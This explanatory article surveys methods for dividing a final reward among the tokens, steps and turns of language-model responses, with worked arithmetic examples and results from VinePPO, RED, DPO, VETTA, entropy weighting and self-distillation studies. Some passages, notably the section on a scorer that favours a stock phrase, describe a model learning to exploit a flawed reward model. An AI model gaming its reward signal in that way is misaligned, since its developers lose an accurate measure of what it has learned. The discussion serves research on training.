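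To explain the by-product theory, 1a3orn compares the model to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game. If the model happens to repeat a word after some good reasoning and then succeeds, training reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning. These updates should cancel on average, as with any irrelevant token, but the words start out rare, so one lucky success can leave their probability inflated for a long time. Meta reported something similar from its own training, in a passage that a commenter quoted. Gibberish usually lowers the reward and fades early in training, but it can increase later, when "some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced".

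As rewards rise during training, the baseline rises too, so each success brings less credit as successes become more common. *A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, an online post that invites rebuttal, overlooks this when it proposes that odd words multiply because rising rewards reinforce them more and more strongly.

Outcome rewards may not be the main cause of the long repetitive loops in o3's reasoning. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher who had studied the model's transcripts reported that the loops came mostly with later safety training, and that before then o3 used some words in unusual senses but repeated itself much less. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the same discussion, 0.55% of reasoning tokens in a newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Those words often made sense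 in place of the English ones, so they look more like ordinary vocabulary than like tokens that serve no purpose.

Another apparent case turned out to be largely a technical fault. A researcher known as Jozdien had found that DeepSeek's R1 often lapsed into gibberish on graduate-level science questions. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) ran the same code with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, the worst gibberish disappeared, and correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. Jozdien accepted that a bad hosting set-up had contaminated the original results, but pointed out that illegible reasoning could be worse than clear reasoning and still better than none. The rerun didn't test that, because nostalgebraist never tried removing the gibberish from the reasoning.

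Meaningless words could help because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so any extra token gives it more computation before it has to answer. Jozdien suspects that odd words arise by accident and then become mildly useful in this way, so removing them would slightly hurt performance. But a small drop would be hard to interpret, because the model would also be working from unfamiliar text, as in the loan experiment.

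A better test would replace the odd words with the same number of neutral tokens. Accuracy should stay the same if only the extra computation matters, and fall if the words carry meaning. In the first case, using filler would have earned credit compared with answering sooner, but choosing "overshadow" over any other filler would have earned none.

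## Dividing the final score among turns, steps and tokens

An odd word or a needless "Wait" can get credit because it is in the same response as a good answer. One remedy is to estimate how much each part of the response contributed to the score and give it only that much credit. Zhang counted 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that change how training divides credit for a final result among the choices that led to it.

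One short solution is enough to compare the main approaches. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" in five parts, with these made-up chances of ending up with the right answer:

| Part of the response | Chance before it | Chance after it | Earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We need to multiply 17 by 24." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "That is 17 × 20 + 17 × 4." | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| "Let's work these out." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
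| "340 + 68 = 408." | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| "I hope this helps." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last column shows the advantage of each part. The advantages add up to 0.5, which is the final score of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.5. Response-level credit with a baseline of 0.5 gives each of the five parts 0.5, including the sign-off. A perfect method would reproduce the last column, but nobody knows the chances in advance, so the accuracy of a method's credit depends on how well it estimates them.

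### Predicting the score with a critic

PPO's critic reads the unfinished response and predicts the final score. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced, turns these predictions into credit. It starts from the surprise at each token, meaning how much better things look after the token than the critic predicted just before it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

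V(s_t) is the critic's prediction before token t, and r_t is any reward that arrives with the token, which is zero until the end. γ discounts later rewards, and training on single responses often sets it to 1. A token's credit is its own surprise plus a fading share of the surprises that follow:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast that share fades. If we treat each part of the solution as one choice and assume that the critic's predictions are exactly right, the credit comes out as follows:

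| Part | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We need to multiply..." | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 |
| "That is 17 × 20..." | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.4 |
| "Let's work these out." | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| "340 + 68 = 408." | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "I hope this helps." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 1, a token's credit is the final score minus the critic's prediction just before the token. That prediction can't depend on which token the model picks, so it is only a baseline, and the average update is correct however bad the critic is. But the credit is noisy, since the opening sentence gets 0.5 here and −0.5 whenever the same opening leads to a wrong answer.

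With λ = 0 and a perfect critic, the noise disappears and each phrase's credit matches the table of earned credit. But if the critic predicts 0.7 after "Let's work these out" when the true chance is 0.9, the phrase gets −0.2 every time it appears at this point, and training steadily discourages it even though it is harmless. A critic that is too optimistic after a useless phrase would steadily encourage it. Finer credit from a poor critic can therefore introduce a consistent bias that response-level credit avoids on average.

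Long responses make this worse. With λ = 0.95, a surprise 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size, so in a response of several thousand tokens, nearly all the credit comes from the critic's predictions rather than the actual result. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces PPO's failures on long reasoning to the way the critic learns.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, measured how accurate the critic's predictions were for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. At each step of a solution, they estimated the true chance of success from 256 fresh continuations. The critic's average error was 0.11, and even late in training only about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of this estimate. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at picking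 the best one.

The critic's errors grew toward the end of the solutions, where one might expect prediction to be easier. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorises how solutions begin, and that later steps are too varied to memorise. Their critics looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in results. But a critic could do that well just by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between two next steps on the same problem.

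### Sampling continuations instead

VinePPO drops the critic and measures the chances directly. After the model has written a response, the software cuts it into reasoning steps. At each boundary it feeds the text so far back into the model, samples K new continuations and averages their scores:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\text{continuation } k \text{ from } s)$$

Every token in a step gets the same credit, which is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it. The software discards the continuations after scoring them, and the rest of the update is ordinary PPO. The main experiments used K = 9.

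In the worked example, the credit would be 0, 0.4, 0, 0.1 and 0 on average, but nine continuations give only a rough estimate. The chance is 0.5 both before and after the opening sentence, so the difference between two samples of nine has a standard deviation of about 0.24. The opening might get +0.2 in one response and −0.3 in another. Unlike a critic's errors, these are unbiased, so they average out.

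The sign-off is credited more accurately. Once the answer is settled, every continuation scores 1, so the sign-off gets exactly zero credit if the software treats it as a separate step. If it falls in the same step as "340 + 68 = 408", it shares that step's credit.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models on grade-school and competition problems, with these accuracies in percent:

| Model and problems | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
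| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RhoMath 1.1B, grade-school | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, competition | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, grade-school | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, competition | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

The comparison with PPO is well controlled, because VinePPO kept PPO's settings and changed only the value estimates. The comparison with GRPO is a little less controlled, because GRPO's settings started from those chosen for PPO, with some further tuning to keep training stable. VinePPO also did better with more continuations (K). On competition problems, the smaller model reached 19.9% with K = 1, 21.2% with K = 3 and 23.0% with K = 9.

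Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the small model and two-thirds of the time for the large one.

Some methods train on the continuations instead of throwing them away. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have the model identify the first mistake in its own failed attempt. They then go back to just before that step, sample a group of new endings and compare them with one another, as GRPO does with whole responses. Only the new tokens get credit or blame from this comparison. If an attempt at 17 × 24 went wrong by writing "17 × 20 + 17 × 5", the opening sentence before that step would get no blame from the new endings.

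They also explain why the starting point should matter. If only a fraction p of the points in a response leave room for a better choice, random restarts mostly land where nothing can be gained. In their analysis, restarting only at useful points cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p², which is 100 when p is 0.1. That assumes useful points can be identified perfectly, which the model can't do. New endings succeeded nearly twice as often when the preceding text was free of errors as when it still contained the mistake. The method still beat GRPO across ten reasoning benchmarks, and it learned two to three times as fast on programming problems. Each batch also contains an ordinary GRPO group, so some credit is still assigned to whole responses.

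### What the continuations cost

Sampling continuations at every step takes a lot of computation that GRPO could instead use for more updates. Singh, Chen and colleagues tested this trade-off in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026). Their 1,668 training runs on six models also covered methods of choosing which problems to train on. They wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study.

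For the main test of finer credit, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. They cut each response at five fixed positions and sampled four continuations from each cut. These continuations took up 91% of all the tokens that the model generated. With the same number of tokens, the sampled method made 50 updates and GRPO made 584. Which method won depended on what they held equal:

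| Held equal | Sampled credit compared with GRPO |
| --- | --- |
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

The deficit is smaller at equal training time than at equal tokens because the model only generates the continuations and doesn't train on them, and generating text in large batches is fast. Using fewer continuations also helped. With one per cut instead of four, the method trailed by 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time.

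Singh and colleagues then allowed longer responses and gave four sampled methods as much training time as GRPO had needed to use up its tokens. None beat GRPO, and the two closest, one of them modelled on VinePPO, were 1.1 points behind. A lightweight critic, which predicted success from the model's own internal states, also gave no advantage once the time spent fitting it was counted. One version was 0.7 points ahead of GRPO at equal tokens but 0.7 points behind at equal training time.

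A further experiment shows that putting more weight on good credit doesn't always help. At a high weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, and the model's output became much less predictable and drifted far from its starting point. This happened even though the sampled credit kept pointing in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of how to raise accuracy.

Differences in set-up may explain why VinePPO clearly beat GRPO while a similar method lost here. Kazemnejad and colleagues cut responses at every reasoning step, used nine continuations, and first trained their models on worked solutions to the same kind of problem. Singh and colleagues tested a version adapted to their own training software, with fixed cuts.

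The two studies also measured different things. VinePPO got higher test accuracy for a given accuracy on the training problems, which is valuable if good problems are scarce and computation is plentiful. Singh and colleagues measured what a method achieves in a short run with a fixed amount of computation. A developer who has run out of hard problems might still prefer the method that uses more computation to assign credit.

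Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, and most of the detailed results come from the 1.5-billion one. The main test limited responses to 380 tokens. At first, the model hit that limit 73% of the time, so part of what it learned was to finish early. Long reasoning and agent runs create many more chances to credit the wrong tokens, so the extra 1.5 points per update could be larger there. But continuations are also longer in those runs, so they take more compute.

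### Redistributing a reward model's score

A reward model computes many values besides its final score, and two methods use these values to divide the score among the tokens with almost no extra computation.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention, the set of weights that determines how strongly it draws on each token when it produces the score. Their method, attention-based credit (ABC), averages these weights over the last layer and gives each token that fraction of the score. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead read off the score that the reward model would give at every point in the response, and reward each token with the change:

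$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Suppose a reward model gives the solution to 17 × 24 a score of 1.0, and would give the bare question 0.2. With made-up attention weights and partial scores, the two methods divide it like this:

| Part | Attention, and so ABC's reward | Score so far | RED's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We need to multiply..." | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| "That is 17 × 20..." | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
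| "Let's work these out." | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| "340 + 68 = 408." | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| "I hope this helps." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

ABC's rewards add up to 1.0, and RED's add up to 0.8, the final score minus the score of the question alone. Attention weights can't be negative, so ABC's rewards within a response all have the same sign, even if some steps are good and others bad. RED can reward a good step and penalise a bad one, but it relies on scores for unfinished text, which reward models are rarely trained on.

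Neither method has to change which behaviour is best. If the token rewards for every response add up to its original score, each policy's average total stays the same, so the best policy does too. Subtracting a number that depends only on the question doesn't change the best policy either. Both papers connect this result to potential-based reward shaping, an older technique that assigns a value to every state and rewards each action with the change in value, so the values of the intermediate states cancel in the sum.

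The guarantee covers the best policy, though, and applies less to the path training takes. Each token's credit leaves out earlier rewards, which is harmless only if they are already fixed when the model chooses the token. With RED they are, because each partial score depends only on the text up to that point. At λ = 1, the partial scores therefore act as a baseline, and RED's average update is the same as before.

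ABC measures attention on the finished response, so a later phrase can draw attention away from earlier tokens. For example, two correct answers might both score 1. If the model stops after "408", the end token gets 5% of the attention. If it adds a sign-off, the sign-off and the end token together get 25%. After "408", the model therefore gets a credit of 0.25 for adding the sign-off and 0.05 for stopping, although the scores are equal. Whenever scores are positive, training would favour phrases that attract the reward model's attention. The proof by Chan and colleagues does not account for this because it assumes that the text so far determines the finished response. That is true of a model that always picks its most likely token, but training samples tokens at random.

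Their results suggest that accurate division was only part of the benefit. They compared ABC with ordinary PPO and with an even split of the score over all tokens, and report the average reward during training:

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Even split | ABC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

An even split contains no information about which tokens matter, yet on dialogue it achieved 86% of ABC's gain. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, ordinary PPO often became unstable but the even split did not, probably because frequent rewards make future reward easier for the critic to predict. On film reviews, however, ABC clearly beat the even split, so attention probably did help identify the tokens that mattered there.

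Li and colleagues found the opposite for ABC on a question-answering task. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model reached an average reward of 1.46 with ordinary PPO, −0.43 with ABC and 3.48 with RED. They suggest that attention doesn't fully capture what determines the reward model's score. They also added random noise to RED's token rewards, about as large as the normal variation between tokens, and corrected the last token's reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat ordinary PPO. This suggests that RED tolerates noisy token rewards, but also that a higher reward is weak evidence that it found the right tokens.

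### The credit hidden in preference training

Although DPO uses no separate reward model, the model it trains contains a kind of token-level reward. For each token, it is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where π_ref is the model before preference training and β is a constant that controls how far training may move from it. Adding this up over a response gives the score that DPO implicitly assigns to the whole. If β is 0.1 and training has raised a token's probability from 10% to 20%, the token's reward is +0.07. If training has lowered it from 10% to 1%, the reward is −0.23.

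*From r to Q* (2024) tests whether these numbers pick out the right tokens. It changes a summary of a post to give a more senior position and a higher salary than the post did. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO gave noticeably different rewards to the false details and similar ones to the rest. The model had learned which kinds of token were to blame from judgments of whole responses alone. But this is a single example, and false facts are easy errors to locate.

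The formula measures how much training has changed a token's probability, so a stock phrase that training made more common has a positive reward by definition, whether or not it improves the response. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that developers can use these token rewards for further training. If the first round made a useless phrase more common, a second round based on these rewards would reinforce it.

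The rewards also shift during training. In *Se-DPO* (2026), which learns token credit as part of DPO, only about a third of the tokens with the highest credit early in training were still in the top fifth at the end. Singh and colleagues tested a reward of the same form. They compared how it changed the update, beyond reweighting whole responses, with an independent estimate of the direction that raises accuracy. The similarity was −0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.84 for sampled continuations.

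### Credit for an agent's turns

When every turn of an agent's run gets the same credit, one wrong command in the third turn can reduce the credit for many good commands that follow.

*RAGEN* (2025) documents a failure it calls the "echo trap", which looks like an extreme case of a verbal habit. Agents trained on simple games, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, improved at first and then collapsed. They kept reusing memorised lines of reasoning, and their output became less varied.

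The evidence is mixed on whether whole-run credit causes agents to collapse during training. Agents trained with PPO, whose critic gives different tokens different credit, usually collapsed later than those trained with GRPO, but they still collapsed. GRPO was more stable on one game, and both methods worked well on a simulated shopping site. An agent that learns from its own runs may narrow its behaviour for other reasons, so finer credit seems to delay collapse at best.

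A natural first step is to treat each turn as one choice and estimate how much it improved the agent's prospects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, do this and then adjust the credit of individual tokens. Their critic makes one prediction before each turn and another before each token. GAE converts each set of predictions into advantages, and the final credit is

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\,\big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \overline{A^{\text{tok}}_k}\big)$$

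for token j of turn k, where the bar denotes the average over the turn and α sets the size of the adjustments. The adjustments average zero within a turn, so they move credit between tokens without changing the turn's average.

In one example, an agent in a simulated house had to look at a book under a desk lamp, with a reward of 10 for success. It went to the desk, picked up the book and switched on the lamp, and these three turns had advantages of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. In the command to pick up the book, an adjustment of +0.180 raised the word "take" to 2.528, and one of −0.695 lowered "from" to 1.653. In the last command, an adjustment of +0.421 raised "desklamp" to 2.296.

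In this set-up, all tokens in a turn share the same later reward, so the adjustments depend only on the critic's predictions. A token gets a negative adjustment if the critic predicted a higher reward just before it than on average over the turn. By the time the agent reached "from", it had already named the right book, so there was little left to gain. The negative adjustment doesn't mean that "from" was a poor choice of word because, as Chen and colleagues warn in their appendix, the adjustments don't show what would happen if another token took its place.

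VETTA did well on all four of its benchmarks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it completed 91.9% of household tasks and 73.8% of shopping tasks, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO in an earlier paper. On shopping tasks, varying the credit while keeping the same critic gave success rates of 59.8% with turn credit alone, 67.4% with token credit alone and 72.8% with both. Adding the token advantages without centring them reduced success to 55.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

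Keeping only the first two of the model's 28 layers in the critic cut the time spent on it by about 90%, and the agents did slightly better than with the full-size critic. The compute needed for finer credit may therefore be less of an obstacle for agents than it was for sampling continuations on mathematics problems.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, also divide credit among turns first and tokens second. Their turn credits always add up to the credit of the whole run, so wrong predictions can distort the shares but not the total. In the arithmetic example, a critic that wrongly predicts 0.7 after "Let's work these out" gives that phrase −0.2 and the next step +0.3, which still add up to the correct 0.1.

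When Ma and colleagues removed the turn-level credit, success fell by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points on three benchmarks. Removing the division among tokens lowered it by 1.6 and 2.1 points on two of them and made almost no difference on the third. Most of the benefit came from telling good turns from bad ones. Their finer credit applies only to the commands that the agent executes. The agent's reasoning and formatting, where stock phrases are most likely to appear, still get the credit of the whole run.

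### When the scorer likes the phrase

Suppose a reward model gives 1 for a correct answer to 17 × 24 and adds 0.1 if the response ends with "I hope this helps". The language model writes the phrase half the time. After a correct answer, the expected score is 1.05 before the response either continues with the phrase or stops, and 1.10 once the phrase is written. An accurate critic therefore gives +0.05 to the phrase and −0.05 to stopping without it. Each raises the phrase's log-odds by 0.025.

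Response-level credit has the same average effect as accurate token-level credit, but with much more noise. If half the answers are correct, it takes around 100 responses for the cumulative average effect to exceed the typical cumulative noise. With accurate token-level credit, every response makes the phrase more likely.

None of these methods would remove such a phrase, and the more accurate ones would reinforce it more reliably. RED would assign the extra 0.1 to the phrase. ABC would probably reward it too, since a reward model is likely to attend to whatever raises its score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient training could make it easier for a model to exploit a flawed reward model, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

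Finer credit helps more when the scorer ignores the phrase. When credit is estimated from sampled continuations, a separate sign-off after a settled answer gets exactly zero, which would largely stop the random drift that response-level credit allows. The experiments above measured accuracy, task success or reward rather than the use of phrases, so we don't know how large this benefit is.

Singh and colleagues found that, with both methods they compared, models in some runs gradually stopped putting the final answer in a box. When a response had no box, the standard checking program accepted the last number instead. Switching to a stricter program that accepted only boxed answers eliminated the drift without lowering accuracy or changing how training divided the credit.

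## Weighting tokens by uncertainty or by a better-informed model

Cheaper methods sample no extra continuations. They keep GRPO's credit for the whole response, A, and multiply it by a positive weight for each token:

credit of token t = w_t × A

Every token in a correct response still gets positive credit, and every token in a wrong one negative credit, but the amount varies. In a correct response, the tokens in "340 + 68 = 408" might each get 1.5 while those in "I hope this helps" get 0.5.

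Credit for an irrelevant token still averages to zero if the token's weight depends only on the text before it. A weight that depends on the chosen token can make that average nonzero, even though it never reverses the sign of any token's credit.

### Uncertain tokens

The simplest weights use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If only two tokens are possible and the model is evenly split, the entropy is 0.69. It is 0.67 for a 60–40 split, 0.33 for 90–10 and 0.06 for 99–1.

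*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote while solving competition problems. More than half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672, which is about the entropy of a 60–40 split between two tokens. The most uncertain tokens were often words that connect one step to the next, such as "wait", "however" and "thus". The most certain were typically word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

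They then trained three models using only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each batch, which amounts to a weight of 1 for those tokens and 0 for the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the most uncertain fifth | Change in response length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +37% |
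| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +24% |

Dropping the other tokens should do little harm, because an update barely changes the probability of a token that the model already writes 99% of the time. The improvement from dropping them is more surprising. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropping them kept the models' choices more varied, so the models explored more solutions. If so, the improvement doesn't show that uncertain tokens contributed more to the reward.

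A model can be uncertain about the next word without being uncertain about the solution. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model unsure whether to write "company" or "company's". *TreeAdv* (2026) reports high entropy at some spaces, brackets and formatting symbols. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most tokens used to plan a solution have high entropy, but most high-entropy tokens only vary the phrasing, and fewer than 10% are used for planning. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) reproduced the gain on mathematics, where training on only the uncertain tokens also worked better than training on a random selection. On problems with images, however, it worked less well than training on all tokens.

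But when *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) generated new continuations from points where entropy had jumped, it got about 1.36 times as many distinct answers as from points where entropy had hardly changed. Those jumps do tend to mark places where a solution can go different ways, though the different answers aren't necessarily better.

Selecting tokens by entropy does little to prevent stock phrases from becoming more or less common by chance. If a model adds "I hope this helps" half the time, the choice between starting the phrase and stopping has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so it would narrowly make the top fifth of tokens by entropy and still be trained on.

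### Hiding parts of the reasoning

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, weight each part of a solution by how much the final answer depends on it. Their software finds up to ten calculations or sentences in a response and replaces each in turn with meaningless padding of the same length. It then measures how far the log-probability of the response's own final answer falls:

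$$I(s) = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all the reasoning}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning with } s \text{ hidden})$$

Within each response, the part with the lowest importance gets a weight of 0.5, the part with the highest gets 4, and the others fall in between in proportion to their importance. The final answer gets 1.5 and all remaining tokens get 1.

As controls, Khandoga and colleagues assigned weights at random and also inverted them, so that the least important parts got the most credit. They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, with three random seeds each, and report these accuracies in percent:

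| Model | Equal weights | Masking | Random weights | Inverted weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The order is mostly what one would expect if the weights were informative, but the gains are small. At the end of training, only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant. Masking increased training time by 32% to 74% and gave no consistent benefit on programming problems.

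Filler can still receive a high weight, as one of the paper's examples shows. The problem is to find how many of 36 dishes someone who avoids mango can eat. The step that calculates how many dishes contain fresh mango had the highest importance, 806. The opening, "Break down the problem step by step", scored 387, while the final subtraction had the lowest score, 102. Under the formula, the opening gets a weight of about 1.9 and the subtraction 0.5.

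The subtraction probably scored low partly because the next sentence repeats its result. A sign-off would come after the answer, outside the text the method tests, so it would presumably keep the default weight of 1.

### A copy that has seen the answer

The weights can also come from the model itself, given extra information. After the model writes a response, the software runs a copy of the model over the same text with the correct answer added to the prompt. If the copy gives a token a higher probability than the model did, the method treats that token as more valuable. This method, called self-distillation, needs only one extra pass over each response and generates no new text.

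The idea works under ideal conditions. In the earlier example, "Wait" leads to success 70% of the time and "So" 50%. If the model writes "Wait" 10% of the time, the word appears in 13.5% of its successful responses and 6.3% of its failures. A copy that could predict successful and failed responses perfectly would therefore reveal that "Wait" helps. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* that this guarantee doesn't hold for a model that has only read a hint, because such a model may change its wording for reasons unrelated to success.

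The most direct use of the copy is to train the model to match its predictions. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, found that accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 updates and then fell. The trained model also began to cite a "reference solution" that it had never been shown. Their own method, RLSD, uses the copy only to adjust the size of the credit:

1. The model writes eight responses to a problem, and GRPO gives each one its usual credit A.
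2. A copy that knows the correct answer rescores every token. The software divides the copy's probability for the token by the model's.
3. In a correct response, this ratio is the token's weight. In a wrong response, the weight is one divided by the ratio, so tokens that became less likely get more blame.
4. The software limits every weight to between 0.8 and 1.2.
5. It averages the result with ordinary equal credit, half and half at first. The share of the new weights then shrinks to zero over the first 50 updates.

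Now suppose the model has to choose between "Therefore" and "Wait", and the choice makes no difference to the score. Half the responses succeed either way, with a credit of +1 for success and −1 for failure. At the start of training, RLSD would give:

| Token | Probability without the answer | Probability with the answer | Credit in a correct response | Credit in a wrong response | Average credit |
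| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Therefore" | 40% | 60% | +1.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| "Wait" | 60% | 40% | +0.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

The final score determines the sign of the credit in every response, but on average training moves the model towards the copy's wording. Under plain GRPO, both averages would be zero. RLSD can therefore consistently raise or lower the probability of a stock phrase, which response-level credit doesn't do.

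On five benchmarks of reasoning about images, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.9% after GRPO and 56.2% after RLSD. In one correct solution to a cube-counting problem, RLSD gave more credit to the decisive subtraction than to "Looking at the image, I see". The 2.3-point gain is surprisingly large given that RLSD changed each token's credit by at most 10%, and only during the first 50 of 200 updates. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, later ran RLSD on text problems with four other models. RLSD scored 0.9 to 2.8 points lower than GRPO on mathematics with all four models. On logic puzzles, it scored higher than GRPO with two models and lower with the other two.

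### Credit that falls on style

Pan and colleagues also measured which tokens changed most when the copy saw a correct solution. Log-probabilities shifted by an average of 0.263 for formatting and style words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but by only 0.083 for numbers, operators and mathematical symbols. The list of style words reproduced in *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) is broad, however, and includes "if" and "no", which can matter a great deal to an argument.

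A copy of the model that has been shown the answer has little need for words that express hesitation, so it gives them a lower probability. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), the gap between the copy's predictions and the original model's was up to 6.8 times the average at "Hmm". *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a response that reached the right answer even though the copy gave one "but" in it a probability hundreds of thousands of times lower than the original model did. The original model wrote the response without seeing the answer, and that "but" may have started a check it needed to get the solution right. The copy's low probability doesn't rule this out.

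*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) tested whether these shifts reflect correctness at all. It rescored each of 400 responses to mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt said a checker had found the solution correct and praised it lavishly, while the other said the checker had found it wrong and condemned it just as strongly. If the shifts reflected correctness, tokens should have moved in opposite directions under the two prompts. But 91% to 96% of the tokens that changed noticeably under both moved in the same direction. Milder prompts gave similar results.

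The largest shifts in probability were again mostly at interchangeable words such as "But", "So", "Let" and "Wait", while the probabilities of digits and operators hardly changed. This is partly because some tokens have little room to change. Once a model has written "340 + 68 =", for example, the next digit is nearly certain regardless of the prompt.

Their method, called CSCR, gives the sensitive tokens less credit. It takes the larger of a token's two shifts, ignoring the sign, as its sensitivity s. The weight is 1 if s is below 0.05, and otherwise

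$$w = 1 - 0.2\left(1 - e^{-10(s - 0.05)}\right)$$

A token with a sensitivity of 0.15 gets a weight of 0.87, and no token gets less than 0.8. CSCR then rescales the weights so that they average 1 within each response. Averaged over five competition benchmarks, the accuracies in percent were:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 47.7 | 69.6 |
| Matching the informed copy | 46.7 | 68.7 |
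| RLSD | 48.7 | 69.3 |
| GRPO | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| CSCR | 53.7 | 73.3 |

These gains don't prove that the style words had been getting too much credit. When He and colleagues gave the same tokens slightly more credit instead of less, the model still did better than with GRPO but worse than with CSCR. Training collapsed when the maximum cut to sensitive tokens' credit was half or more, probably because a model needs those words to write coherent text. The researchers also didn't report whether the style words became rarer.

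Another of their experiments shows that token-level credit can itself cause a verbal habit, although this one was much cruder than a stock phrase. For the most sensitive tokens, they let the informed copy decide whether the credit was positive or negative. This reversed the sign for only about 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but within about 30 updates the reward fell to zero and the model was endlessly repeating words such as "the" and "but". The copy had raised the probability of these words far more often than it had lowered it, so the new credit reinforced them.

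### Separating style from substance

One remedy, from Pan and colleagues, is to show one copy of the model a correct solution and other copies incorrect ones, all labelled as correct. The difference between the copies' predictions then adjusts each token's credit without changing its sign. A preference for brisk, confident wording should appear in all the copies and largely cancel out. The method beat GRPO by 0.1 to 1.4 points on mathematics and by 3.3 to 7.4 points on logic puzzles.

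A similar comparison failed badly for Nguyen and colleagues. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, using helpful and misleading hints that another model had written. When averaged over a response, the token scores separated correct from incorrect solutions no better than chance. Five ways of adding the scores to the credit gave accuracies of 24% to 34%, compared with 64% for GRPO. Unlike the method of Pan and colleagues, these five could reverse a token's credit. The two kinds of hint also differed in format.

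Self-distillation did work on biology questions, where training raised accuracy by about 27 points. On these questions, scores from a copy of the model that was given the answer separated right from wrong responses well. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking for this separation before using such scores as credit. The check is necessary, but passing it doesn't show that the credit reaches the right tokens within a response.

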